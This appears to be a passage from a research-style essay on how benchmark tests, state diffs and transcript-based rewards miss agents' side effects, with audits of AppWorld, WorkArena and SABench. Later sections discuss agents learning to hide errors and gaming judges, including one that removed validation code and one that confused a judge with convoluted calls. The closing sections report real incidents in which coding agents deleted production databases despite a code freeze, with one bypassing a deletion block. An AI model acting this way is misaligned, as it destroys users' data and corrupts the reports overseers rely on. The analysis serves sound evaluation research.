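(Ana, 30), (Ben, 30), (Chloe, 30), (Chloe, 30)

One test converts this list into a dictionary, a data structure that holds one entry for each receiver:

Ana → 30, Ben → 30, Chloe → 30

The second request to Chloe is for the same amount as the first and overwrites its entry in the dictionary, so the test finds no difference between the dictionary and the expected shares. The other tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether older requests are still there and unaltered. The duplicate passes these too, because it is in a table that was supposed to change, it does not affect any older request, and no test counts the new requests.

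The fix is a single condition that requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of count.

The tests for a music queue task had the same weakness. They compared the songs as a set, which counts a repeated item only once, so an agent could add the same song twice and pass. Abrich points out that a full comparison would treat the changes as multisets, which also record how many times each item occurs.

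With a count added to each type of task, the tests rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music that nobody had asked for, so adding a count doesn't enforce the whole frame condition.

### The rest of the audit

Abrich used mutation testing, in which a tester introduces a known fault and sees whether the tests detect it. He edited correct runs from AppWorld and from WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on ServiceNow. Some edits left out part of the work or changed a requested value, and others added a change that nobody had requested. A separate check of the saved data established whether each edit had made the outcome wrong.

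| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs graded | Rejected | Passed, but harmless or unconfirmed | Passed, confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The tests checked the postcondition well. Even the nine WorkArena runs that passed with a field left out were correct, because the form had filled in the requested value by default.

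In the 48 AppWorld runs with an unrequested change, the change was a repeat of the last write. The runs cover 16 types of task, each in three variants. In 33 runs, the repeat added no new write to the database. For example, liking a song that the user already likes does nothing. The repeat had an effect in only 15 runs, and the tests passed 6 of those, so the figure of 6 in 48 understates how often these tests missed a duplicate that changed something.

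WorkArena failed for a different reason. Its check compares the requested fields of a saved form with the correct values, but relies on a script in the web page to set a flag when the agent alters any other field. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich ran the check once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no valid result because WorkArena assigned a new serial number each time or the extra field could not be filled in.

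He then ran the check after every field entry. This caught all 12 runs in which the extra field came first and all 4 in which it was a drop-down menu filled last. It missed all 8 in which the extra field was a text field or a link to another record and came last. According to Abrich, a browser reports a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which in these runs happened at the click on "submit". A modified check that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs in its test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

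The saved record contained the extra value the whole time. Comparing the record's other fields with their defaults could have revealed it without any flag, but Abrich did not test that fix.

### Planted errors and natural ones

These results do not show how often agents make such errors or how often the tests miss them. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests' source code, so he knew where to look. The three variants of a task almost always get the same verdict, so the six false passes in AppWorld are closer to two findings than to six. Abrich has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, but he has published his code and evidence.

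AppWorld's published runs from 2024 provide some evidence about natural errors. Agents created a payment request in 249 of them and sent an identical call twice in 29. In 6 of those 29, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, at least 9 of them on a test that required exactly one request. None of the 89 passing runs contained a repeated request, so the published runs include no case where this mistake led to an undeserved pass. These runs also come from a different part of the benchmark than the two types of task with the missing count.

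In a similar audit, which Abrich cites, Sun altered correct end states in three benchmarks, including AppWorld. The benchmarks' own checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes to unrelated data in the ToolSandbox benchmark. This fits Abrich's finding that test authors check the requested work more thoroughly than they check everything else. Developers also use such tests as training rewards, so a missing condition can affect training as well as benchmark scores.

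### Subtracting authorised writes from the call record

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for side effects without comparing two saved databases. It introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. A program takes the agent's successful writes from the record of its calls and removes the ones the user authorised:

CD(*τ*) = set(*W*(*τ*)) \ (*A*ₑₓₚₗᵢ꜀ᵢₜ ∪ *A*ᵢₘₚₗᵢ꜀ᵢₜ)

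Here *τ* is the record of the run and *W*(*τ*) is the sequence of successful writes in it. The backslash means "without". The first authorised set contains the writes that the task permits. The second allows one kind of bookkeeping, marking an email as read when the agent has also replied to it, forwarded it or otherwise dealt with it. The remaining writes are unauthorised, and the paper calls them collateral damage (CD). The program describes each write by its tool, its action, its target, the fields it alters and whether anyone outside the organisation can see it.

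To find out whether the agent met the user's goal, the program replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting state and inspects the result. This check is separate from the check for unauthorised writes. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's urgent complaint, and the ticket system contains a linked ticket about the same problem. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then commented on the ticket. They met the goal, but nobody had authorised the comment.

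Each model attempted each task once, which gives 2,211 runs.

| Runs | Number | With an unauthorised write | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2,211 | 337 | 15.2% |
| Runs that met the goal | 1,972 | 252 | 12.8% |
| Runs that met the goal on an unambiguous task | 1,477 | 60 | 4.1% |

The fall from 12.8% to 4.1% comes from the scoring of ambiguous tasks. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request fits more than one object. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one, so the authorised set is empty and any write counts as collateral damage. These tasks have no end state to check, and the program counts the goal as met in all 495 of their runs. The agent guessed instead of asking in 192 of those runs, which make up about three quarters of the 252 runs in the second row.

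Guessing which email to forward is a fault, particularly since the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. But 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%) is the better figure for how often an agent does its job and also something extra.

A model's success rate did not reliably predict how often it made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of their runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Across all models, the rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These writes were about twice as common when the target was linked to other objects, such as a series of meetings or a ticket in another tool, as when it stood alone or only involved people outside the organisation.

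These rates depend on which writes are counted. If only writes that outsiders can see count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%. Three people who did not know the program's verdicts judged 106 possible writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six cases, they would have allowed a write that the program flagged, so the program is probably somewhat strict. On the remaining 28 writes, they could not agree on what the user had authorised.

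The formula also has the same weakness as AppWorld's payment test. Because set(*W*(*τ*)) keeps only one copy of identical writes, an agent that sent the same reply to an email twice would appear to have sent it once. Counting the writes would fix this here too.

### Where replaying calls works, and where it doesn't

SABench can rely on the call record because its office is simulated. The developers wrote every tool, so they know everything a call does. If an agent adds a comment to a ticket, the simulation stores the comment and nothing else happens. The call record therefore contains every write, and replaying those writes reproduces the end state exactly.

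A real office system has rules that the call record does not contain. The record would contain only the update for the ServiceNow case in which one update set off 88 field changes. If the user had authorised that update, subtracting it would leave nothing, and the program would report a clean run. A replay could find the other changes only if it included a working copy of the company's business rules. Comparing saved copies of the real tables doesn't require knowing the rules.

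A state diff and a call record miss different things, as four events show.

| Event | State diff | Call record without authorised writes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a customer as requested, and the database also deletes 36 orders | Lists the 36 orders | Lists nothing |
| The agent runs `tidy.py`, which deletes 40 files | Lists the 40 files | Lists at most one command |
| The agent makes a private folder public, then private again | Lists nothing | Lists both calls |
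| A colleague edits a record during the run | Lists the edit as if the agent had made it | Lists nothing, correctly |

### The edge of the monitored area

A diff can only cover the state that someone saved. If a developer copies the database before and after a run but not the server's files, a configuration file that the agent deletes will not appear in *D*.

A less obvious limit applies to simulated copies of a service, where a diff can only show effects that the copy reproduces. Pysklo and colleagues built their copies to return the same responses as the real services for the requests that their tasks use. They treat notifications, analytics and caches as irrelevant because the agent never sees them. That is reasonable for measuring whether the agent can do its task. But if closing a ticket in the real service notifies 40 people, even a complete diff of a copy without notifications will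 not show that the same call would have disturbed them at a company.

### Effects after the end state

The program saves *s*ₙ before any delayed effects occur, but *s*ₙ often already contains their cause. In the earlier `crontab` example, a diff that covers the schedule will show the lost backup job immediately. In a simulated environment, a developer can also move the clock forward by a day or a month and save a second end state. Neither approach shows how people outside the environment will react.

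### Harmless differences

Two runs that do the same thing rarely leave identical databases, because record numbers, timestamps and randomly generated codes differ each time. The developer has to put these fields in *N*, or the program raises false alarms. For instance, WorkArena's new serial numbers made 27 of Abrich's planned comparisons unusable. The developer can find many of these fields by letting the environment run for a while without an agent and computing the diff.

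If *N* is too large, it hides real changes. Ignoring the field `updated_at` is usually safe, but a rule that ignores every date and time would also hide an appointment that the agent moved from Tuesday to Thursday. Ignoring a whole log because it keeps growing would hide the deletion of older entries, but a rule that ignores only new entries would still reveal it.

### Changes that the agent reverses

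An agent might give itself administrator rights, read the company's salary records and then remove the rights. Comparing the permissions before and after the run would show no difference. The same is true if the agent makes a folder public for ten minutes, even if a stranger downloads everything in it.

If the agent makes a change and reverses it through separate calls, the call record shows both. Saving the state after every step would also catch the reversal but would use more resources. If a single script makes and reverses the change, however, both can happen between two saved states, and the transcript may name only the script. An audit log that records each change is then the best evidence.

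### Reading and leaking

When an agent uploads a customer list to an outside server, the original list doesn't change, so comparing it before and after the run won't reveal the upload. If the developer controls the receiving server, as in a test, comparing that server's state before and after the run can show the copy. Otherwise, a network log may record that data left the machine.

An agent can also leak information in conversation, which a comparison of databases can't detect because no record changes. In some of Thinkingbox's hotel cases, for example, the agent must not reveal a confidential classification to the customer. Li and colleagues therefore added a language-model judge that checks the agent's final response in 30 of the 507 cases. In the other 477, the test checks only the database, so an agent passes if it correctly cancels a booking but tells the guest that the booking is still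 valid.

### Systems that nobody can copy

A state diff is easiest to compute in a test environment that the developer can reset. A company's live mail system or customer database may be too large to copy for each run, or may belong to a provider that doesn't offer copies. The developer may be able to save only the tables that the agent is likely to touch, so the diff would miss changes elsewhere.

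An agent's work can also involve several systems at once. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring the state that agents work in, argues that a saved state must cover both the local machine and remote services, and that the two must be consistent with each other. If the files are copied at 10:00 and the database at 10:05, an invoice that a colleague created at 10:03 can appear in the database without its file, as if the agent had deleted the file. A copy from before the run also lets someone undo damage, which may justify the resources needed to make it. The paper notes that an agent may break a live system before its user notices.

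When other people use the system during the run, the diff mixes their changes with the agent's. Abrich had this problem on a small scale, because WorkArena runs on a ServiceNow system that other users can write to. The cleanup between his runs covered only what his own test account had written. On a busy live system, the agent's changes could be a tiny part of *D*. The developer could use an audit log to keep only the changes made by the agent's account. But automatic rules may run under a system account, so this filter could also remove the cascades that the diff was meant to find.

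If no copy of the environment from before the run exists, a judge with read-only tools can still look for harm that remains visible in the live system. The state judge in Setia and colleagues' tests is one example.

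## What training does with changes the reward cannot see

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, each run receives a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward runs more likely. A transcript-based reward R(*o*) depends only on the transcript *o*, so two runs with the same transcript get the same reward even if they changed the environment in different ways.

In the disk example, a reward that included a state diff would give a lower score for deleting the folder with the invoices than for deleting one with only build archives. The agent still couldn't tell the folders apart without looking. But if one folder in ten held something valuable, those runs would lower the average reward for deleting without looking, and training would make the agent list the folder first more often. With the transcript-based reward, the losses never lower the average, so the agent can't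 learn from them.

What the agent learns depends on how the unseen change relates to the reward. If the two are unrelated, training neither encourages nor discourages the change. If a harmful way of working is quicker or uses fewer resources, training reinforces it. If the agent can influence what the transcript records, training can reward it for leaving out unfavourable information.

### Indifference

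When an unseen change does not affect the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages it. Abrich makes this point about the duplicate payment request that receives full reward. Training would not correct an agent that sends duplicates, for example because it retries calls, and would not push an agent towards sending them. The reward in his case comes from tests of the database, but the same problem affects any reward that leaves the change out. He identifies three published training methods that compute their rewards only from the results of these tests, apparently on a set of tasks that includes the payment task.

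Training can change a habit that the reward ignores, as a by-product of other learning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. As its reward on held-out tasks rose steadily, the model also became much more likely to hallucinate tool use on a separate test, in which the right tool was missing or only an irrelevant one was available. The test did not measure damage to an environment, but the result is a reason to check whether training has changed unrewarded behaviour.

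### Pressure through cost

In a hypothetical clean-up task, the reward is 1 if the transcript looks like a success, minus 0.01 per step. A careful agent lists the folders and opens unfamiliar files before deleting anything, which takes 12 steps. A hasty agent deletes straight away and finishes in 5. In 20% of its runs, the hasty agent destroys a file that somebody needs, a loss of 5 on the same scale, but the transcript doesn't show it.

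| | Careful clean-up | Hasty clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 − 12 × 0.01 = 0.88 | 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95 |
| Average unseen loss | 0 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.00 |
| True value | 0.88 | −0.05 |

The hasty clean-up does more harm than good, but training favours it because it earns 0.07 more reward than the careful one. If the loss rate is *p*, the two methods are equally good when 5*p* = 0.07, or *p* = 1.4%. Above that rate the careful method is better, but the reward is the same whether the loss rate is 2%, 20% or 100%.

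Detecting the losses would not always be enough to fix this. If a perfect judge noticed every loss and withheld the 1 point for success, the hasty clean-up would earn 0.95 − *p* on average, which is below 0.88 only if *p* is above 7%. For loss rates between 1.4% and 7%, training would still favour the hasty clean-up, because the agent loses only 1 point for a file worth 5 points to its owner.

If the loss rate is 20% and the judge catches a share *q* of the losses with no false alarms, haste earns 0.95 − 0.2*q*, so catching just over 35% of them is enough for care to earn more. The transcript judge in the tests by Setia and colleagues caught 60% of harmful runs, which would be enough here. But if the transcript doesn't record the losses, *q* is 0.

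A developer can also penalize carelessness when the transcript doesn't show the resulting loss. For example, a transcript shows whether the agent listed a folder's contents before deleting it. Suppose tests with state diffs have shown that deleting a folder without listing it destroys a needed file in one run out of five, and the penalty for destroying one is 5 points. The judge can then deduct the average, 1 point, from every run that deletes a folder without listing it. This is unfair to the four runs in five that destroy nothing needed, but the average penalty is correct for training.

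Per-step penalties like the one in this example are common. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training agents in generated environments, subtracts a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences of tool calls. Some methods instead discount later rewards. A discount of 1% per step would reduce the reward for success to 0.89 after 12 steps and 0.95 after 5, almost the same as in the table.

Training with a language-model verifier can also produce shorter runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and differed only in their data. The agent's average number of turns fell by 11% with the data that used a language-model verifier and rose by 32% with the other data. The tasks also differed, so the verifier may not be the cause. The shorter runs were often better, too. The original model had sometimes got stuck repeating malformed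 calls, and on one task training cut the number of turns from 113 to 12. Fewer turns can mean less wasted effort or fewer checks, and the count alone doesn't show which.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) reports that longer training raised an agent's success rate to 65%, but that the agent reached this rate by removing validation code from the software it was supposed to repair. The paper suggests stronger rewards, such as language-model judges. A judge would have a good chance of catching this fault if the transcript contained the agent's edits.

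### Reward for concealment

An agent can also get more reward by changing what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that model's scores. In their analysis, the evaluator sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

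Let *s* now stand for the whole sequence of states in a run, and O(*s*) for what the evaluator sees of it. G(*s*) is the run's true value. After seeing *o*, the evaluator gives each possible sequence *s*′ a probability B(*s*′ | *o*), which is the evaluator's belief. The run's apparent value is the average over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

Ĝ(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | O(*s*)) × G(*s*′), summed over all *s*′.

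The overestimation error of a run, E⁺, is the amount by which Ĝ exceeds G, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds Ĝ, or 0. Averaging over all of an agent's runs gives its true value J, its apparent value Ĵ and its average errors, and these are related by

Ĵ = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing one agent with another:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the agent has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
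- **Overjustification**: the agent has a lower underestimation error but a lower true value. It gives up some real value to make a better impression.

Their Theorem 4.5 compares an agent that is best by true value with one that is best by apparent value. If neither is best by the other's standard, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The second agent has a higher Ĵ and a lower J than the first, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

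The theorem assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. To conclude that training leads to the second agent, Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons, a learner that treats the evaluator as having seen everything, and training that finds the best agent for the learned reward. They further assume that the evaluator's odds of choosing one run over another depend on the difference in their apparent value. Neither people nor language-model judges choose so regularly, and real training stops well short of the optimum. The theorem therefore shows which way training pushes an agent, but not how far the agent will go.

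Both faults can arise without the agent intending them, if it tries different ways of working and some happen to leave a better-looking record.

#### The installation example in numbers

In the software example from the first section, the agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also discard the error messages, but the published error figures imply that a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one. The evaluator reads a log of the output, which records a successful installation whether or not the agent discards error messages.

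If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing it (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points). Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely and so values such a log at −2. Suppose also that CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does after the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
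| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best choice, but training selects a policy that discards them because a visible failure brings the total to −4, while a hidden one looks like −2 to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Training would stop favoring discarded errors only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

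Suspicion can also do harm by causing overjustification. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the driver. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4 and an installation with visible errors at −2.5. Training then selects the installation, even though it will probably fail, because it proves that the agent hid nothing.

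Another example by Lang and colleagues is closer to `rm` and other commands that print nothing when they succeed. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, whose installer is silent by default unless there is an error. When the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, training selects an agent that skips NumPy, and the evaluator gives it nearly full credit for work it didn't do. When the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent installs NumPy with detailed output that the evaluator would rather not read.

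In these examples the judge reads only the output. Most transcripts also contain the calls, so a judge would see that the agent had added `2>/dev/null` to the command, and could see that it never tried to install NumPy. Including the calls removes the easiest forms of concealment, but an agent could still discard errors inside a script or hand the work to a subagent whose calls the judge doesn't receive.

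#### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

If the trouble comes from assuming the evaluator saw everything, a learner that knows what the evaluator saw and believed might do better. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their two examples. The ordinary method never found the best behaviour, and the corrected method found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the right answer. The evaluator was simulated, and the learner knew its exact beliefs, which no developer knows for a real evaluator.

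The corrected method failed in the case shown in the table. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two outcomes from the feedback. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, true values of 11 for both produce the same choices as 1 for success with errors left visible and 21 for success with errors discarded. A learner that infers the second pair of values will train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

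Their Theorem 5.2 shows that feedback cannot reveal a change in the values of runs if the evaluator's average stays the same for every possible observation, because the evaluator will still make the same choices with the same frequency. The theorem counts only changes that could come from assigning points to individual states. In some cases, including the NumPy example, no such change exists beyond adding a constant to every run's value, so the feedback is sufficient. Small errors about the evaluator's beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned values.

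In the disk example, comparisons of transcripts could therefore teach a reward model how bad an unchecked deletion of `tmp` is on average, but not how much worse it is to lose the invoices than the build archives, because both runs look the same. The reward model can learn that difference only if somebody inspects the environment in at least some runs. Lang and colleagues mention one such approach, which mixes a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

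### When omitted values compete with rewarded ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, the person's overall welfare falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

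The result depends on all the attributes sharing one limited resource, so that raising any one of them leaves less for the others. The agent can therefore always gain by taking some of that resource from an attribute its objective omits. In the paper's example, a website ranks posts by advertising revenue and engagement quality, and leaves out diversity and community well-being. All four compete for users' limited attention. As the agent keeps moving attention towards the two attributes in its objective, the total value rises at first and then falls.

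An agent rewarded for free disk space is in a similar position, because every file takes up space that it is rewarded for clearing. In the clean-up example, steps are limited and checking a file uses some. Other losses can be avoided without giving up any reward. Correcting a supplier's account number takes the same call and number of steps as replacing it with a wrong one, so this result gives no reason to expect more wrong numbers.

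Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. This requirement is close to the frame condition from the previous section, but it is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

### Why the damage may be smaller in practice

A model may already have learned to be careful before it is trained with a transcript judge. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers some support for this. Plaut trained four open-weight models on pairs of runs that a language model had scored for safety, then on pairs scored for helpfulness alone, using instructions with every mention of safety removed. The models kept 84% of their safety gain relative to training on helpfulness only. He trained on half of the 144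 tasks and tested on the other half, with a different model scoring the tests.

One of the tasks is much like the disk example, in that the user asks for as much free space as possible and the agent should infer that important files have to stay. But a language model makes up the output of every tool in this test, so there is no real environment where a file could disappear without a trace in the text. The 84% therefore measures care that is visible in transcripts, such as asking the user first, and not unseen damage.

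Plaut's models also showed little caution before training, so training had little to preserve. All 19 open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety and typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Across his training configurations, safer models were consistently less helpful, although the training data included runs that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

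Careful habits may also fail to carry over to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on runs that a program had checked for safe effects. One model's completion rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar office tasks, and from 74% to 83% on an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over less well than efficiency, because the model had tied it to particular tool names. Adding labels such as "destructive" to the tool descriptions improved confirmation on unfamiliar tools only slightly.

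Another reason to expect less damage is that many rewards include a state check. *EnvFactory*, for instance, combines three terms:

R = α × R(trajectory) + (1 − α) × R(state) − γ × P(length).

The trajectory term compares the agent's calls with a reference, the state term compares the final databases, and the last term penalizes length. The state term can detect an unwanted database change, but its weight limits how much the change lowers the reward. If α is 0.5, a run with the right calls and a completely wrong database still gets half the reward before the length penalty.

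The state check may also be incomplete. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of training tasks for agents that operate computers, acknowledges that its programmed reward "only sees what the reward author chose to instrument". Its developers therefore ran a strong model on each candidate task and compared the program's score with that of a judge who saw the final screen. A persistent disagreement suggested a fault in the reward or the task. This method can reveal a wrong colour or a missing chart label, but it will miss a side effect that neither score covers.

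Some training systems never check a real environment. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents for workplace software and computes every reward from the record of tool calls, without contacting the real service. This is fast, but training omits any consequences the service would add. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a judge sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. The method corrects the reward for the judge's rates of false passes and false failures. This can cancel errors that occur at a steady rate, but it can't distinguish a clean run from a damaging one with the same final screenshot.

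### Evidence from training runs

No research paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report training agents with rewards from a transcript judge and then measuring their side effects in a real environment. AI companies may have unpublished results. One company found its agent mining cryptocurrency during training, but not through a planned measurement. The case for pressure and concealment is therefore based on theory, invented examples and experiments that measure related things.

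Several of those experiments show that judges used as rewards make the kind of error the theory depends on. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-using agents, finds that they err mainly by accepting unfinished tasks as successes. The judges rely more on the agent's written history than on the screen. In Lang and colleagues' terms, they have a high overestimation error, and an agent could earn a higher reward by writing a better account of the same work.

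*VeriCUA* (2026) measures the judge's accuracy during training. Two training runs started from the same agent and differed only in the judge. Both judges could request an additional check before giving a verdict. The prompted judge agreed with a program's verdict on 77.8% of the agent's runs. The specially trained judge agreed on 81.4%, so nearly one in five of its rewards was still wrong by the program's standard. The program checked whether the task succeeded, so these figures don't show how many successful runs also did damage.

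Agents can learn to exploit such errors. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, an agent learned to fill its write calls with increasingly complex code, which confused the language-model judge into passing failed runs. The developers stopped this by adding a style check. The transcript included the calls, so the agent exploited the judge's errors in interpreting them rather than a gap in the record.

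A logged summary can differ from what actually ran, so a reward based on the summary can also credit an agent with work it never did. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes Polar, a training system that addresses this problem. Setia and colleagues similarly recommend that the rewards used to train monitors come from evidence that the agent's own account can't influence.

A developer could run the missing experiment with existing technology. They could train copies of one agent on the same tasks in a simulated office, some with a transcript-based reward and others with a reward that includes a state diff, and count unrequested changes at regular intervals. If the counts stayed level under the transcript-based reward, training would be better described as indifferent to these changes. If they rose with the step penalty, that would be evidence that the penalty encourages them.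 To look for concealment, the developer could count how often the agent discards output, moves writes into scripts or reports work that doesn't appear in the diff.

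## Mishaps with agents in ordinary use

Three well-known accounts from 2025 and 2026, published by people who lost data, describe deletions by coding agents. A laboratory study of agents with mail and shell access covers cases involving messages, permissions and running costs. Classifying these cases requires a fourth label besides stated, implied and absent. A change is **misreported** if the transcript describes it falsely.

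### PocketOS and Railway

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date of the deletion, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

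The agent was doing routine work, which Crane does not specify, in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes this as misinterpreting the task, while Crane says the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives an account between these two, in which nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

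The call was a single web request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The agent authorised it with an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious.

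Crane does not reproduce the response to the request. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another Railway customer, meirelon, reports that the same operation returns `{"volumeDelete": true}` even when the volume still exists. This is one user's bug report about volumes that no service is using. If it is correct, the response does not show whether a volume was deleted, let alone what it contained.

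The request deleted the live database and, as far as Crane could see, every recent backup, because Railway kept those on the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. He doesn't describe how he noticed the loss, but he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. Crane treats this reply as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. A transcript shows whether the agent opened the documentation, but the guess is harder to verify unless the harness kept the agent's reasoning from before the call. The agent wrote its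 explanation afterward and may simply have produced a plausible one.

Reports of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored the old backup and was helping his customers rebuild the bookings made after it from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment service Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The "significant data loss" in the OECD summary therefore fits his first post but not the outcome. Crane's short note confirms the recovery, but the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

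A judge who knew Railway's rules would probably have thought the loss was permanent. Earlier that month, another customer had lost a volume, apparently in the same way. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` took effect immediately and permanently, whereas customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard. But Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that PocketOS's own backups only looked unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the agent's, so the same call in a transcript now means much less damage.

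Those copies do not help with every deletion. Another customer asked for the same help after accidentally deleting part of a database with a database command. A reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* said the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway had a snapshot.

The transcript explicitly showed the deletion of the volume, since the call names the operation. A reader could infer the loss of the backups if they knew that Railway's documentation warns of it. Nothing in the transcript showed that the volume held live customer data, unless the agent had looked up the volume's ID earlier in the run. A judge could still have flagged the run from the transcript alone, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent had used a token from an unrelated file. But the judge could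 not have known whether the agent had deleted a test database or a company's customer records.

Railway's documentation also describes a block that prevents AI agents from running the command for deleting files from a volume. That block would not have stopped this agent, which bypassed Railway's command-line program and sent its request directly.

### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent had to ask before changing anything. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

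The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that it later told Lemkin it had panicked when queries came back empty. SaaStr adds that Lemkin had not realised the development version of the app used the same database as the live version. The commands therefore destroyed real records, which would not have happened with a separate test database.

Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project. In one post, which appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he raised the possibility that Replit had deleted the database since his last session. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted everything without permission during the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent answered yes and listed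 the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. An agent that correctly admits to causing damage can still misstate its extent. This one also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although SaaStr says Lemkin had been working with it for nine days.

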